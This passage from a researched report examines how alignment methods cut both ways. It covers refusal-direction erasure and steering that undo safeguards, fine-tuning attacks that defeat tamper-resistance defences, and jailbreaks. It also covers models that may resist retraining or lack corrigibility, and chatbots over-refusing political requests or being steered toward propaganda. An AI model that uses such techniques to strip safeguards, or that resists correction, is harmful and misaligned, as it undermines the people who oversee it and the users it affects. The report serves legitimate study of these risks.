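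This is the mechanism that West and Aydin describe. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that their findings could help people manipulate models, but they compared different traits and layers, not more aligned models with less aligned ones. They also note that their finding is a correlation and that an unknown third factor could cause both the separation and the steerability.

Other evidence points the opposite way, at least for prompting. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) tested whether interventions could reverse a model's default recommendation between two options. A Llama base model, without the usual post-training, reversed in 67% of the conditions, compared with 25% for a GPT model and 1.7% for a Claude model. The post-trained models' defaults were harder to shift, but the models come from different companies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of alignment training. Still, the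 results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that more alignment makes inversion easier.

"Better aligned" can mean two things, which causes some of the confusion. A model may distinguish good from bad more clearly, which helps someone steer it toward the bad. It may also lean more strongly toward the good by default, so that steering it toward the bad takes a larger change to its activations. In the two-number example, subtracting 0.3 from an honesty activation of 0.2 makes it negative, but subtracting 0.3 from an activation of 1.5 does not.

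*Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model's strong default made steering against it harder but came nowhere near preventing it. Without steering, the model gave the word "Good" a probability of 91.4% and "Bad" only 3.3%. Steering toward positive sentiment succeeded 98% of the time, and steering toward negative sentiment succeeded 88% of the time, although it had to move the probabilities much further.

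A model's default position can also make one direction of steering look easier than the other. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), prompts moved seven frontier models about twice as far toward authoritarian positions as toward the opposite ones. The models started closer to the opposite side and so had further to move, which means the larger shift may not show that they follow authoritarian prompts more readily.

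The form of the training matters as well as the amount. Research in 2024 found that refusals in many chat models depend largely on one direction. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) notes that erasing this direction makes a model comply with harmful requests, while amplifying it makes the model refuse more. Its proposed method amplifies the direction to strengthen safety. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) reports that erasing the direction removed refusals in 13 models with up to 72 billion weights. It also cites work in which erasing the direction was much less effective after training on longer refusals, which spread the safety signal over many tokens.

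*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) suggests that refusal is easy to undo partly because of how developers happen to train models. They often use example refusals that begin with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry". Each example pushes the model's activations in a similar direction, so the whole behaviour ends up concentrated there. The experiments covered only one small model, with 1 billion weights, but in that model more varied openings spread the refusals over more directions and made them harder to remove. Two models could therefore refuse equally often and still differ greatly in how easily someone could undo the behaviour.

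None of these studies tests the paradox directly by measuring how hard one model is to invert at several stages of alignment training. The evidence so far shows that inversion is possible and that cleanly represented traits are easier to steer, which is enough to make steering research goal-neutral. It doesn't show that better-aligned models are easier to invert. If they were, each improvement in alignment would help the people trying to undo it.

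### The search for one-directional methods

One response to methods that work equally well in both directions is to look for methods that don't. Domenic Rosati, then a doctoral student at Dalhousie University, proposed this in *Asymmetric control in LLMs*, a project plan for the research programme AI Safety Camp. Rosati used "control symmetry" to mean the degree to which a technique that can align a model can equally be used to misalign it. Steering appeared to be symmetric, as did model editing, which changes particular facts a model has learned. The main benchmark for model editing scored methods by how well they made a model state falsehoods.

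The plan was to define control symmetry, measure it in existing methods, and then try to develop a method that could steer a model only toward helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Rosati openly doubted that this would work ("Not convinced? Neither are we"). If one-directional methods proved impossible, researchers should have evidence of that and "be much more careful" in developing control techniques. Rosati also noted the risk that a method might seem one-directional only because nobody had tested it in situations where it could be reversed.

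The project changed course. Its main product was *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati and colleagues, 2024), a framework for judging a kind of tamper resistance, namely whether a model resists further training toward harm. In a post with the same title, the team explained that the symmetry of steering, editing and preference training had motivated the work, but they left steering and editing out of scope. They conceded that a defence against harmful fine-tuning would be useless if someone could still undo refusals by steering. Resistance to steering is also of little use in a model that anyone can retrain.

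Their framework also shows why the original aim is so difficult. It defines a harmful dataset as one the defender does not want the model's behaviour to reflect. A developer who considered criticism of the government harmful could put such criticism in the dataset and apply the same defence.

The arithmetic of steering works the same way for a direction and its opposite. To allow one and block the other, a developer has to add a check, such as a classifier or a set of examples, that contains somebody's definition of good. Another developer can replace that definition and keep the method. Any method meant to work in only one direction has this problem if someone has to specify what "good" means. This fits the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. If the thesis is true, a technique for making systems kind to humans should also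 work for making them kind to something else.

Steering may be easier in one direction when a trait depends partly on facts about the world, as truthfulness does. Facts are consistent with one another, so a model pushed toward falsehood in general might contradict itself and become less capable. That would make truthfulness somewhat easier to instil than its opposite. But a propagandist needs a model that lies about a few subjects and is reliable on everything else, and a few lies might cause little inconsistency. Pre-training data could also make decent behaviour slightly easier to instil, because most people who write online are reasonably decent and a model may imitate them more readily than a villain. The uneven results on MACHIAVELLI and on sentiment are compatible with mild asymmetries like these but are too limited to establish one.

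Aydin and West, with other colleagues, propose a remedy in *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025). They suggest rewriting the pre-training data as the experiences of a single narrator who learns values along with facts. A text on forestry might become a lesson from a kind grandfather who also teaches stewardship. They expect this to make knowledge and values much harder to separate, leaving no clean direction to invert, but they haven't tested it. They also admit that developers would have to commit to a set of values from the beginning. They suggest having existing aligned models rewrite the data, so that the new model would absorb those models' values. Models with different values would presumably pass theirs on just as deeply.

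Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, pre-trained a model with 3 billion weights and a separate control channel that the ordinary text of a conversation cannot alter. The channel steered the model more strongly than prompts or changes to activations steered comparable open models. It also withstood attempts to counter-steer the model through its input, while the other methods did not.

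Such a barrier protects whatever behaviour the operator chooses from being changed by users. A model can be one-directional in the limited sense that its goal is fixed and a barrier stops people from changing it. The method that builds the barrier is still goal-neutral, and the developer decides which goal it protects.

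## Training that makes a model's goals hard to change

A protected control channel like the one Castillo and colleagues built can stop users from changing a model's behaviour through conversation, but someone who has the weights can still train the model further. Goal preservation is the attempt to keep a model's goals or behaviour fixed through that training. Tamper resistance is how well a trained behaviour survives further training.

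### Why developers want safeguards to last

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct its mistakes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had published and which people were downloading over three million times a month.

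People can also weaken a safeguard by accident. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning models on harmless data made them more willing to answer harmful requests, with very little loss of ability. A company that only wanted to teach a model about its products could cause this without noticing.

Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to increase the resources this takes. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) set the ambitious target of making a public model so resource-intensive to retrain for a harmful task that a wrongdoer would rather build a new model from scratch.

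### Simulating later training

Henderson and colleagues tried to reach this target by simulating the wrongdoer's fine-tuning while they trained the model. In a small experiment with an older type of language model, they made it hard to retrain the model to identify people's gender, but it could still learn to classify their professions.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to a modern chat model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), works as follows:

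1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, for example by training it to refuse harmful requests.
2. The developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model for 64 steps.
3. The developer measures how much of the safeguard the copy has lost, and adjusts the original model so that a similar attack would do less damage.
4. In the same adjustment, the developer trains the original to keep its general abilities.

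The researchers repeated steps 2 to 4 up to 750 times. In simplified notation, the training looks for the weights θ that minimise

a · E[S(attack(θ))] + b · R(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and S is large when the attacked model has lost its safeguard. E means the average over many different attacks. R is large when the original model has become worse at predicting ordinary text or when its internal activity has changed a lot. The numbers a and b set how much each part counts.

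Suppose version A of a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, but only 20% after an attack, while version B refuses 95%, and still refuses 80% after an attack. Ordinary safety training favours A because it measures only how the model behaves before an attack. In the formula, let S be the share of harmful requests that the attacked model answers, which is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Suppose also that B has lost more general ability, so that R is 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B. If a and b are both 1, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.6, and training moves toward B because lower scores are better. If the developer lowers a to 0.4, A scores 0.42 and B scores 0.48, so training moves toward A.

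The choice of S mattered a great deal. Henderson and colleagues trained their model to make the attacker's measure of progress as bad as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model did badly for the first few steps of an attack and then recovered quickly. An S that rewarded the attacked model for being uncertain about the next word worked better, and the resistance it produced eventually lasted throughout the simulated attack.

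The test used multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, on which guessing gives 25% accuracy. The table shows accuracy after further training, averaged over up to 26 kinds of attack. RMU is an older method that scrambles a model's internal activity on a chosen subject.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, after attack | TAR, after attack | General knowledge without and with TAR |
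|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR kept the model's accuracy close to random guessing in two of the three subjects, but lowered its general knowledge score by about 11 percentage points. It did much less to preserve refusals. After further training, prompts designed to get around refusals worked 63.9% of the time on the TAR model, compared with 72.5% on a model with ordinary refusal training. The TAR model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3. The refusal result is more relevant to goals, because a goal is more like a tendency to refuse than a lack of knowledge.

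Tests by other researchers have been less favourable. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, including five with special defences, and searched for the most damaging version of each of nine kinds of tampering. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, tampering could raise every model above 0.74 while preserving at least 90% of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. The TAR model's highest harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But even before tampering, the TAR model answered only 18% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model, partly because it often ignored the required answer format.

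Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences and tested them on three models. None withstood a full-strength attack. Against a much weaker one, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, some carefully tuned defences did well. One of them, Booster, reduced a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. This suggests that current methods may prevent some accidental damage, even though they don't stop a determined attacker.

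Casper and colleagues found a similar gap between claims and outside tests. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but the best result other researchers have confirmed is resistance to several hundred training steps.

### Leaving knowledge out

Another approach is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One learned from unfiltered text and the others from text without material on dual-use biology.

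Their filter began with a list of technical terms taken from papers on risky biology. It kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, which was more than 90% of them. The strictest version removed the rest. In the last phase of training, a milder version used a classifier to read the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

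The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of biology papers they had removed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid a leading post-training safeguard.

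This is a big relative improvement, but undoing it costs little in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues agree that a few thousand extra steps cost little, and think data may be the real obstacle. The dataset they used for their own tests, together with its exam questions, cost over $200,000 to make.

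Maiwald and colleagues tested a case where data were easy to get. Protein language models learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, much as chatbots learn from text. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data and later fine-tuned the models on the sequences they had removed. Restoring the lost performance cost only about $80 in computing, even for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights.

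Two other studies used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens, rather than whole documents, from the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

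In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one after every 50 steps of ordinary pre-training. They then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on to match an unfiltered one. A model with about 1 billion weights needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pre-training data.

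Filtering had a greater effect on larger models in Rathi and Radford's study and in the protein study, where it also became harder to undo. Glarou and Jaggi did not see this with filtering alone, but their method became much harder to undo as models grew. If that trend continues, the protection could be much stronger in frontier models, but the largest model in these studies has only 3 billion weights.

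### What depends on the goal

Data filtering works for any subject. Rathi and Radford used it effectively to remove knowledge that most people would want a model to have. A government could use it to keep a model from learning about a massacre.

Filtering training data can keep a model ignorant of certain facts, but it seems to be a poor way to make the model's goals hard to change. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data with toxic text filtered out. These models were not consistently harder to retrain toward harm than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that facts are easier to keep out because they are precise and appear in few documents. A tendency such as rudeness, or loyalty to some set of principles, requires no precise knowledge, so a model can easily pick it up again.

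TAR could in principle protect any behaviour, because the developer supplies both S and the accompanying data. For refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answers served a particular politician, the same formula would penalise any loss of loyalty to that politician, even if that loyalty were hidden from users. This is an inference from the mathematics. The published tests cover gender identification, three fields of dangerous knowledge and refusals, and none tried to make a harmful goal last. Since TAR protected even refusals only weakly, there is little reason to think it would currently protect a harmful loyalty much better.

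The evidence is more direct for methods that add text than for methods that remove it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that pre-training on descriptions of well-behaved AI made models better aligned, and that pre-training on descriptions of misaligned AI made them worse. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) notes that both effects lasted through post-training, and uses similar documents to instil compassion for animals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) puts the desired assistant's whole character into pre-training, on the theory that values present from the start may last longer.

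The persistence of instilled values appears to be goal-neutral, at least in small part. But these models went through ordinary post-training, which was not meant to remove the values. Ordinary training can also erode such values. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* cites one study in which training in step-by-step reasoning tended to do this.

A related method, consistency training, rewards a model for giving similar answers when someone rephrases a question or asks it several times. A model can be consistently wrong, though developers often treat the method as harmless. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute applied seven versions of it to 108 models deliberately trained to be misaligned.

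Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored, and two of the methods did so in 80% of runs. But all seven methods more often increased sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. The researchers' explanation is that consistency training weakens behaviour that changes with the wording of a prompt and strengthens behaviour that is already stable.

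The method is therefore not fully goal-neutral. It favours stable behaviour, but a harmful goal could be as stable as a good one. The study did not measure whether the strengthened flaws were harder to train away later, so it is only indirect evidence about lock-in.

OpenAI has reported a more hopeful result. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded fifteen traits, including honesty and caution. They then trained the model to give unsafe medical answers. It remained better aligned than a comparison model given the same harmful training. It also resisted prompts that pushed it toward harm, but prompts could still improve its behaviour.

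This looks like the one-directional control that Rosati hoped for, but to confirm it, researchers would have to train another model on fifteen harmful traits and see whether those persist less well. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not report such a test, and they say more work is needed to find out where the persistence comes from.

### Locked-in mistakes and corrigibility

If tamper resistance works, it also makes mistakes hard to correct. The simulated attack in TAR is a period of fine-tuning on certain data, and the method cannot distinguish fine-tuning by who does it or why. Someone trying to repair a harmful goal would face the same resistance as someone trying to remove a good one.

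Changing a model's goals currently costs little, because a few hundred steps of training can undo most safeguards and presumably most mistakes too. Suppose a future method made a model's goals so durable that changing them cost a tenth as much as the original training. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that would be $10 million. A hostile government could afford that, but most criminals couldn't, and neither could a university that had found a serious flaw in a public model.

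A developer can avoid part of this problem by keeping a copy of the model from before the protection was added. The copy would not help people who have only the released version. It also wouldn't help if the mistake was already in the pre-training data, because every later copy would contain it. Casper and colleagues point out that developers may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

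Such mistakes are likely. Developers can test how a model behaves but cannot yet check what goal it has learned. Even a goal that was right at first can become outdated, which is the weakness of static alignment. Models may also resist retraining even when no method was designed to make them do so.

Corrigibility is a system's openness to correction. Jagadeesh and colleagues argue that a capable system should respond to human feedback instead of rigidly pursuing one interpretation of its objective, especially when people are unsure what they want or have not fully specified it. They tried to train corrigibility, among other traits, and found that recent models are still relatively weak in it.

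A developer would like a model to accept corrections from responsible people and resist changes by everyone else. These aims conflict most directly when the weights are public. A system can check who is giving an instruction in conversation, but a training step changes the weights without any such check. A method like TAR can try to block certain kinds of changes, such as those that make a model less willing to refuse, but it works the same way whether a regulator or a thief is doing the training. For a private model, the developer can leave the goals easy to change and control who has access to the weights, though this doesn't protect anyone from the developer.

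How durable training should be therefore depends on what a developer wants to preserve. If a filter removes too much biology from the training data, someone can give the model a textbook, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models make good use of information supplied this way. They suggest that companies could give only trusted users access to databases of dual-use knowledge. A mistaken goal is harder to repair, because it affects what the model does with everything it knows. The case for lasting protection is strongest for narrow areas of dangerous knowledge, where the evidence that it works is also best. Current methods protect a model's broader goals only weakly, and developers would need much more confidence that those goals are right before using stronger methods.

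## Alignment methods used for political control of chatbots

Governments and company owners already use ordinary alignment methods to control how chatbots answer political questions. They have little need for training that resists tampering, because they run the models or regulate the companies that do, and can change any answer they dislike. The two best-documented cases are China's rules for chatbots and the 2025 changes to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

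Ball and Hackemann discuss both cases in a position paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They distinguish censorship, which makes information unavailable to users, from manipulation, which influences people to someone else's advantage, often without their knowledge. They compare techniques by access, computing power, depth, the expertise required and how easily someone can change them.

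| Stage | Expertise | Ease of change | Reported political use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | High | Moderate to difficult | Chinese companies remove text that contains banned keywords |
| Post-training | Moderate to high | Moderate | Chinese companies train models to refuse set questions |
| Run-time control | Low to moderate | Easy | Changes to Grok's system prompt altered its political answers |

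### How Chinese companies build in compliance

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. In AGORA's English text, Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. It also forbids discrimination and protects people's privacy and reputation.

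In China, a company that discovers its public chatbot producing illegal output must stop the output, report it and correct the model, for example by training it further. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the government. The rules don't apply to companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to the public, so they don't restrict research on how to instil the goals that China requires in public chatbots.

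A national standard in force since 1 November 2025 sets out what compliance involves. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is an English version. The standard lists 31 risks, from subversion to copyright infringement, and covers all three stages of shaping a model.

Before collecting training data from a source such as a website, a company must check a sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must then filter all its data, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and human checks. The recommended keyword list has at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each of the eight risks listed under socialist core values, and the company updates it weekly.

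In post-training, the company can use a bank of test questions to find unacceptable answers, train the model to avoid them and test it again. It can also fine-tune the model on examples that human annotators have labelled. The annotators must have training in the relevant laws and pass an assessment. They do the same job as InstructGPT's contractors, but use the state's list of risks.

Once the chatbot is in use, the company must scan what users type and suspend service to people who repeatedly enter banned content. The standard also describes testing the model with three sets of questions.

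| Questions | Minimum number | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | At least 90% of answers are acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | The model refuses at most 5% |

The last set includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. A company could pass the refusal test by blocking everything that mentions Chinese politics, but it would then fail this one. The regulator wants the chatbot to discuss these subjects acceptably, which is much harder than keeping it silent. Even so, some companies have rejected every question about Xi Jinping, according to Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*.

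It's unclear how strictly the authorities apply these requirements. CSET doubts that they can enforce the more demanding measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Several of those companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, helped draft the standard.

### Where the larger figures come from

Ball and Hackemann give much higher numbers. They write that the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model will refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

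Both figures come from a July 2024 Wall Street Journal article. *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes the passage. The newspaper attributed the first figure to unnamed "people familiar with the matter", and the quoted passage gives no separate source for the second.

The low end of each range is ten times the minimum in the 2025 standard. Both sets of figures could be accurate, since the standard sets only a minimum and the regulator may have asked for more in 2024. The standard's figures are the better ones for the current rules, because a later Wall Street Journal report, which Keegan summarises in *Chinese AI chatbots reportedly must answer 2,000 questions, prove censorship compliance*, also gives 2,000 questions and a 95% refusal rate.

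The standard requires at least 20 must-refuse questions on each of 17 risks, but it doesn't require half of the refusals to be political. Three of the risks are plainly political: subverting the state, harming national security or the national image, and separatism. In a set of exactly 500 questions, these three could account for 60 to 220, or 12% to 44%. The share could be higher in longer lists, and other categories, such as "false and harmful information", could also include political questions.

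The clearest change in 2026 was in enforcement. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) that the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training data and output as part of a campaign in which the authorities removed over 5.6 million pieces of content. The campaign's stated targets were false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, so it isn't good evidence that political censorship became stricter. New rules on companion chatbots took effect in July 2026, but they exclude ordinary question-answering services, as the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) explains.

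### Changes to Grok's system prompt

Musk publicly promised to "fix" Grok answers he disagreed with, on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary genders. According to Ball and Hackemann, the tone of Grok's answers changed soon after these interventions. Grok also began promoting claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. The changes apparently came from edits to the system prompt.

After changes to Grok that included an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", the chatbot produced antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and disputed the death toll of the Holocaust. xAI apologised for the antisemitic replies and blamed an update to the code around the model. It had earlier blamed the replies about South Africa on an unauthorised change to the prompt.

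Ball and Hackemann describe the South Africa replies as a deliberate attempt to promote Musk's agenda. Musk's announcements support this reading for some of the changes, but they don't show who ordered each edit. If xAI's explanation is right, the South Africa case is worrying for another reason, because one person with access to a text file changed the politics of a widely used chatbot.

Editing a system prompt works only because post-training has already taught the model to follow instructions, so even this simple form of control depends on alignment research. It's also imprecise, because a few words can affect answers on subjects their author never considered.

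### Censored text in Western models

Chinese censorship can also affect models whose developers never intended to censor anything. Much of the Chinese text on the public web has passed through state controls before developers train models on it. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models censored their answers to questions in simplified Chinese.

The most detailed evidence comes from a study in Nature, which Osmonbekov (2026) described for Fortune in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*. The researchers searched for Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open dataset used to train language models. They also found that several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media at rates between 3% and nearly 10%, which suggests that the models were trained on the material.

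To measure the effect of state-scripted news, the researchers took a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights that had been trained on little or none of it, and trained the model further on 6,400 such items. Its answers were then more favourable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 items, it described China as democratic, whereas the original had called China an autocracy.

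The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models in this way, so they asked the models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88.2% of the time for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o. In a wider test covering 37 countries, governments of countries with less press freedom also tended to be described more favourably in the country's main language than in English.

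The retraining experiment is the stronger evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers controlled the material added to the model's training. But they tested one older model and added the material in concentrated form after its original training, whereas in a commercial model's training data it is scattered among trillions of tokens. The language comparison covers real products, but Chinese and English texts differ in many ways besides censorship.

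These experiments mostly concern official text that a state adds to the web, and don't isolate the effect of the text it removes. Neither adding nor removing text requires an alignment method. A government that controlled its press would influence foreign models in this way even if nobody had invented RLHF, and Western developers could reduce the effect by filtering their data.

Alignment training may have more to do with a second pattern that Osmonbekov describes. Meta's independent Oversight Board asked ten commercial models to write political criticism. They refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about five freer ones, although the tests took place in Australia. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but fulfilled all five about Donald Trump.

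Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch in most of its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia. Developers may have trained such models to avoid helping with illegal acts without specifying whose laws apply. Such refusals aren't inevitable, since Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests. Neither the Board's tests nor the Nature study showed that Beijing had deliberately manipulated the companies.

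### What alignment methods add to older forms of censorship

Governments controlled information long before chatbots, and China can block foreign models. Article 20 of its 2023 rules provides for technical measures against foreign services that don't comply, and Western chatbots are not available in the country. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge the objection that censors don't need alignment methods. The objection is right about foreign models, because a block works however a model was trained.

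A government that blocks foreign chatbots still wants the economic benefits of domestic ones. Human censors can't read every answer before a user sees it, and keyword filters are imprecise. A filter that blocks any conversation containing "Tiananmen" stops questions about the 1989 massacre, but it also stops a tourist from asking when the square opens, and it misses questions about "the events of that June". Post-training can teach a model to tell these requests apart and to answer sensitive questions in the approved way.

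Chinese companies also still use cruder methods. Ball and Hackemann cite Financial Times journalists who saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi, which was then replaced with a refusal. Training had evidently not prevented the answer, so a filter probably caught it afterwards.

Post-training also seems to hide facts more often than it removes them. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* describes open models from Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax that often refuse to answer or give false answers about Tiananmen, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. But they sometimes answer correctly, so they must have learned the facts in training, and anyone with the weights may be able to recover those facts. Better filtering of the training data could prevent this, though it would take far more effort than training a model to refuse.

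Users can sometimes get around the controls with jailbreaks. Ball and Hackemann note that, from a libertarian point of view, jailbreaks could serve as "freedom insurance", much as private networks help people get past internet censorship. If so, research that makes models harder to jailbreak also helps censors.

A government could censor chatbots without alignment methods, but it would have to choose between a chatbot that might criticise the government and one that refuses so often that few people want to use it. Alignment methods let it have a useful assistant that mostly stays within political limits. Nobody has measured how large this advantage is, and Chinese companies would have wanted most of the same techniques anyway, to make products that people will pay for.

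### How much a biased chatbot changes opinion

Control over a chatbot's answers matters less if the answers don't change what people believe. The best test of covert manipulation so far is an experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They assigned 3,160 people at random to one of three groups:

- One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up.
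- Another used an unmodified chatbot.
- The last group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that earlier survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because those experiments put people into persuasive conversations that a real chatbot can't force on its users.

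AI systems can be persuasive when people do engage with them. In experiments with 6,923 people, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Its advantage seemed to come from supplying more information more quickly. Tadepalli (2026) concludes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that such results don't translate into real-world persuasion. The covert experiment suggests this may be partly because political subjects seldom come up for long enough in ordinary use.

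If the one-percentage-point effect held for 100 million users, it would change about a million people's answers, enough to decide a close referendum. The experiment covered a single policy over eight weeks, and its participants could presumably read and hear other views. A government that also controls schools and television could repeat the same message for years with less to contradict it.

The experiment tested manipulation, and its result may not apply to censorship. A chatbot that withholds all mention of a massacre can leave a young user with no reason to ask about it, without having to persuade them of anything. There is no comparable estimate of how censorship affects people's beliefs, so the small effect of covert arguments is reassuring about Grok-style bias but much less so about China's refusal lists.

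### Who decides what counts as misuse

All alignment suppresses some answers and encourages others, so calling a particular use "misuse" requires a standard. Ball and Hackemann accept that societies disagree about where free speech ends and punishable hate speech begins. They propose a deliberately narrow definition, under which a use is misuse if it meets either of two conditions:

1. It violates internationally recognised human rights, including the freedoms of expression and thought and access to information in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.
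2. It serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of billions of users, who can't see the decisions or challenge them.

China's censorship of the Tiananmen massacre meets the first condition fairly clearly, since it keeps people from learning about a historical event. The Grok changes fit the second condition better, at least if Musk ordered them for his own ends.

Other cases are harder to judge. The Universal Declaration permits limits on rights to protect public order in a democratic society, and Chinese officials defend their restrictions on grounds of social stability. Germany bans Holocaust denial, while the United States permits it, so a chatbot that follows German law withholds speech that is legal elsewhere. Most people would not call this misuse, but that judgment depends on the content of the law and the courts that oversee it. The second condition may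 also be too broad. A company that tells its chatbot to recommend the company's own products serves a private interest through an instruction that users can't see.

The Chinese standard mixes widely shared aims with political ones. China Media Project (2025) judged that China's approach to AI safety does protect citizens but puts the political security of the regime first. Many of the standard's 31 risks, such as defamation, invasion of privacy and discrimination, would be familiar to regulators in a democracy. Companies can use the same keyword lists, classifiers and fine-tuning for all of them. A critic of Chinese censorship would want to remove a few of the risks, but engineers could use the same methods for the rest.

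## The bird flu papers and review before publication

China's rules apply to chatbots that companies offer to the public. Biosecurity reviewers have tried to act earlier, when a scientist is about to publish a result that someone else could misuse. Their best-known attempt concerned two papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus, both of which were eventually published.

### How biologists came to review papers

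The 2001 mousepox paper came from an Australian project to make a contraceptive for wild rodents. Instead, the altered virus killed vaccinated mice and mice with a natural resistance to mousepox. Smallpox is a related virus, so some readers feared that the paper showed how to make smallpox deadlier. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, recounts that most earlier proposals for preventing biological attacks had dealt with physical access to germs. After the anthrax letters of late 2001, officials and scientists began to discuss limits on what biologists could publish.

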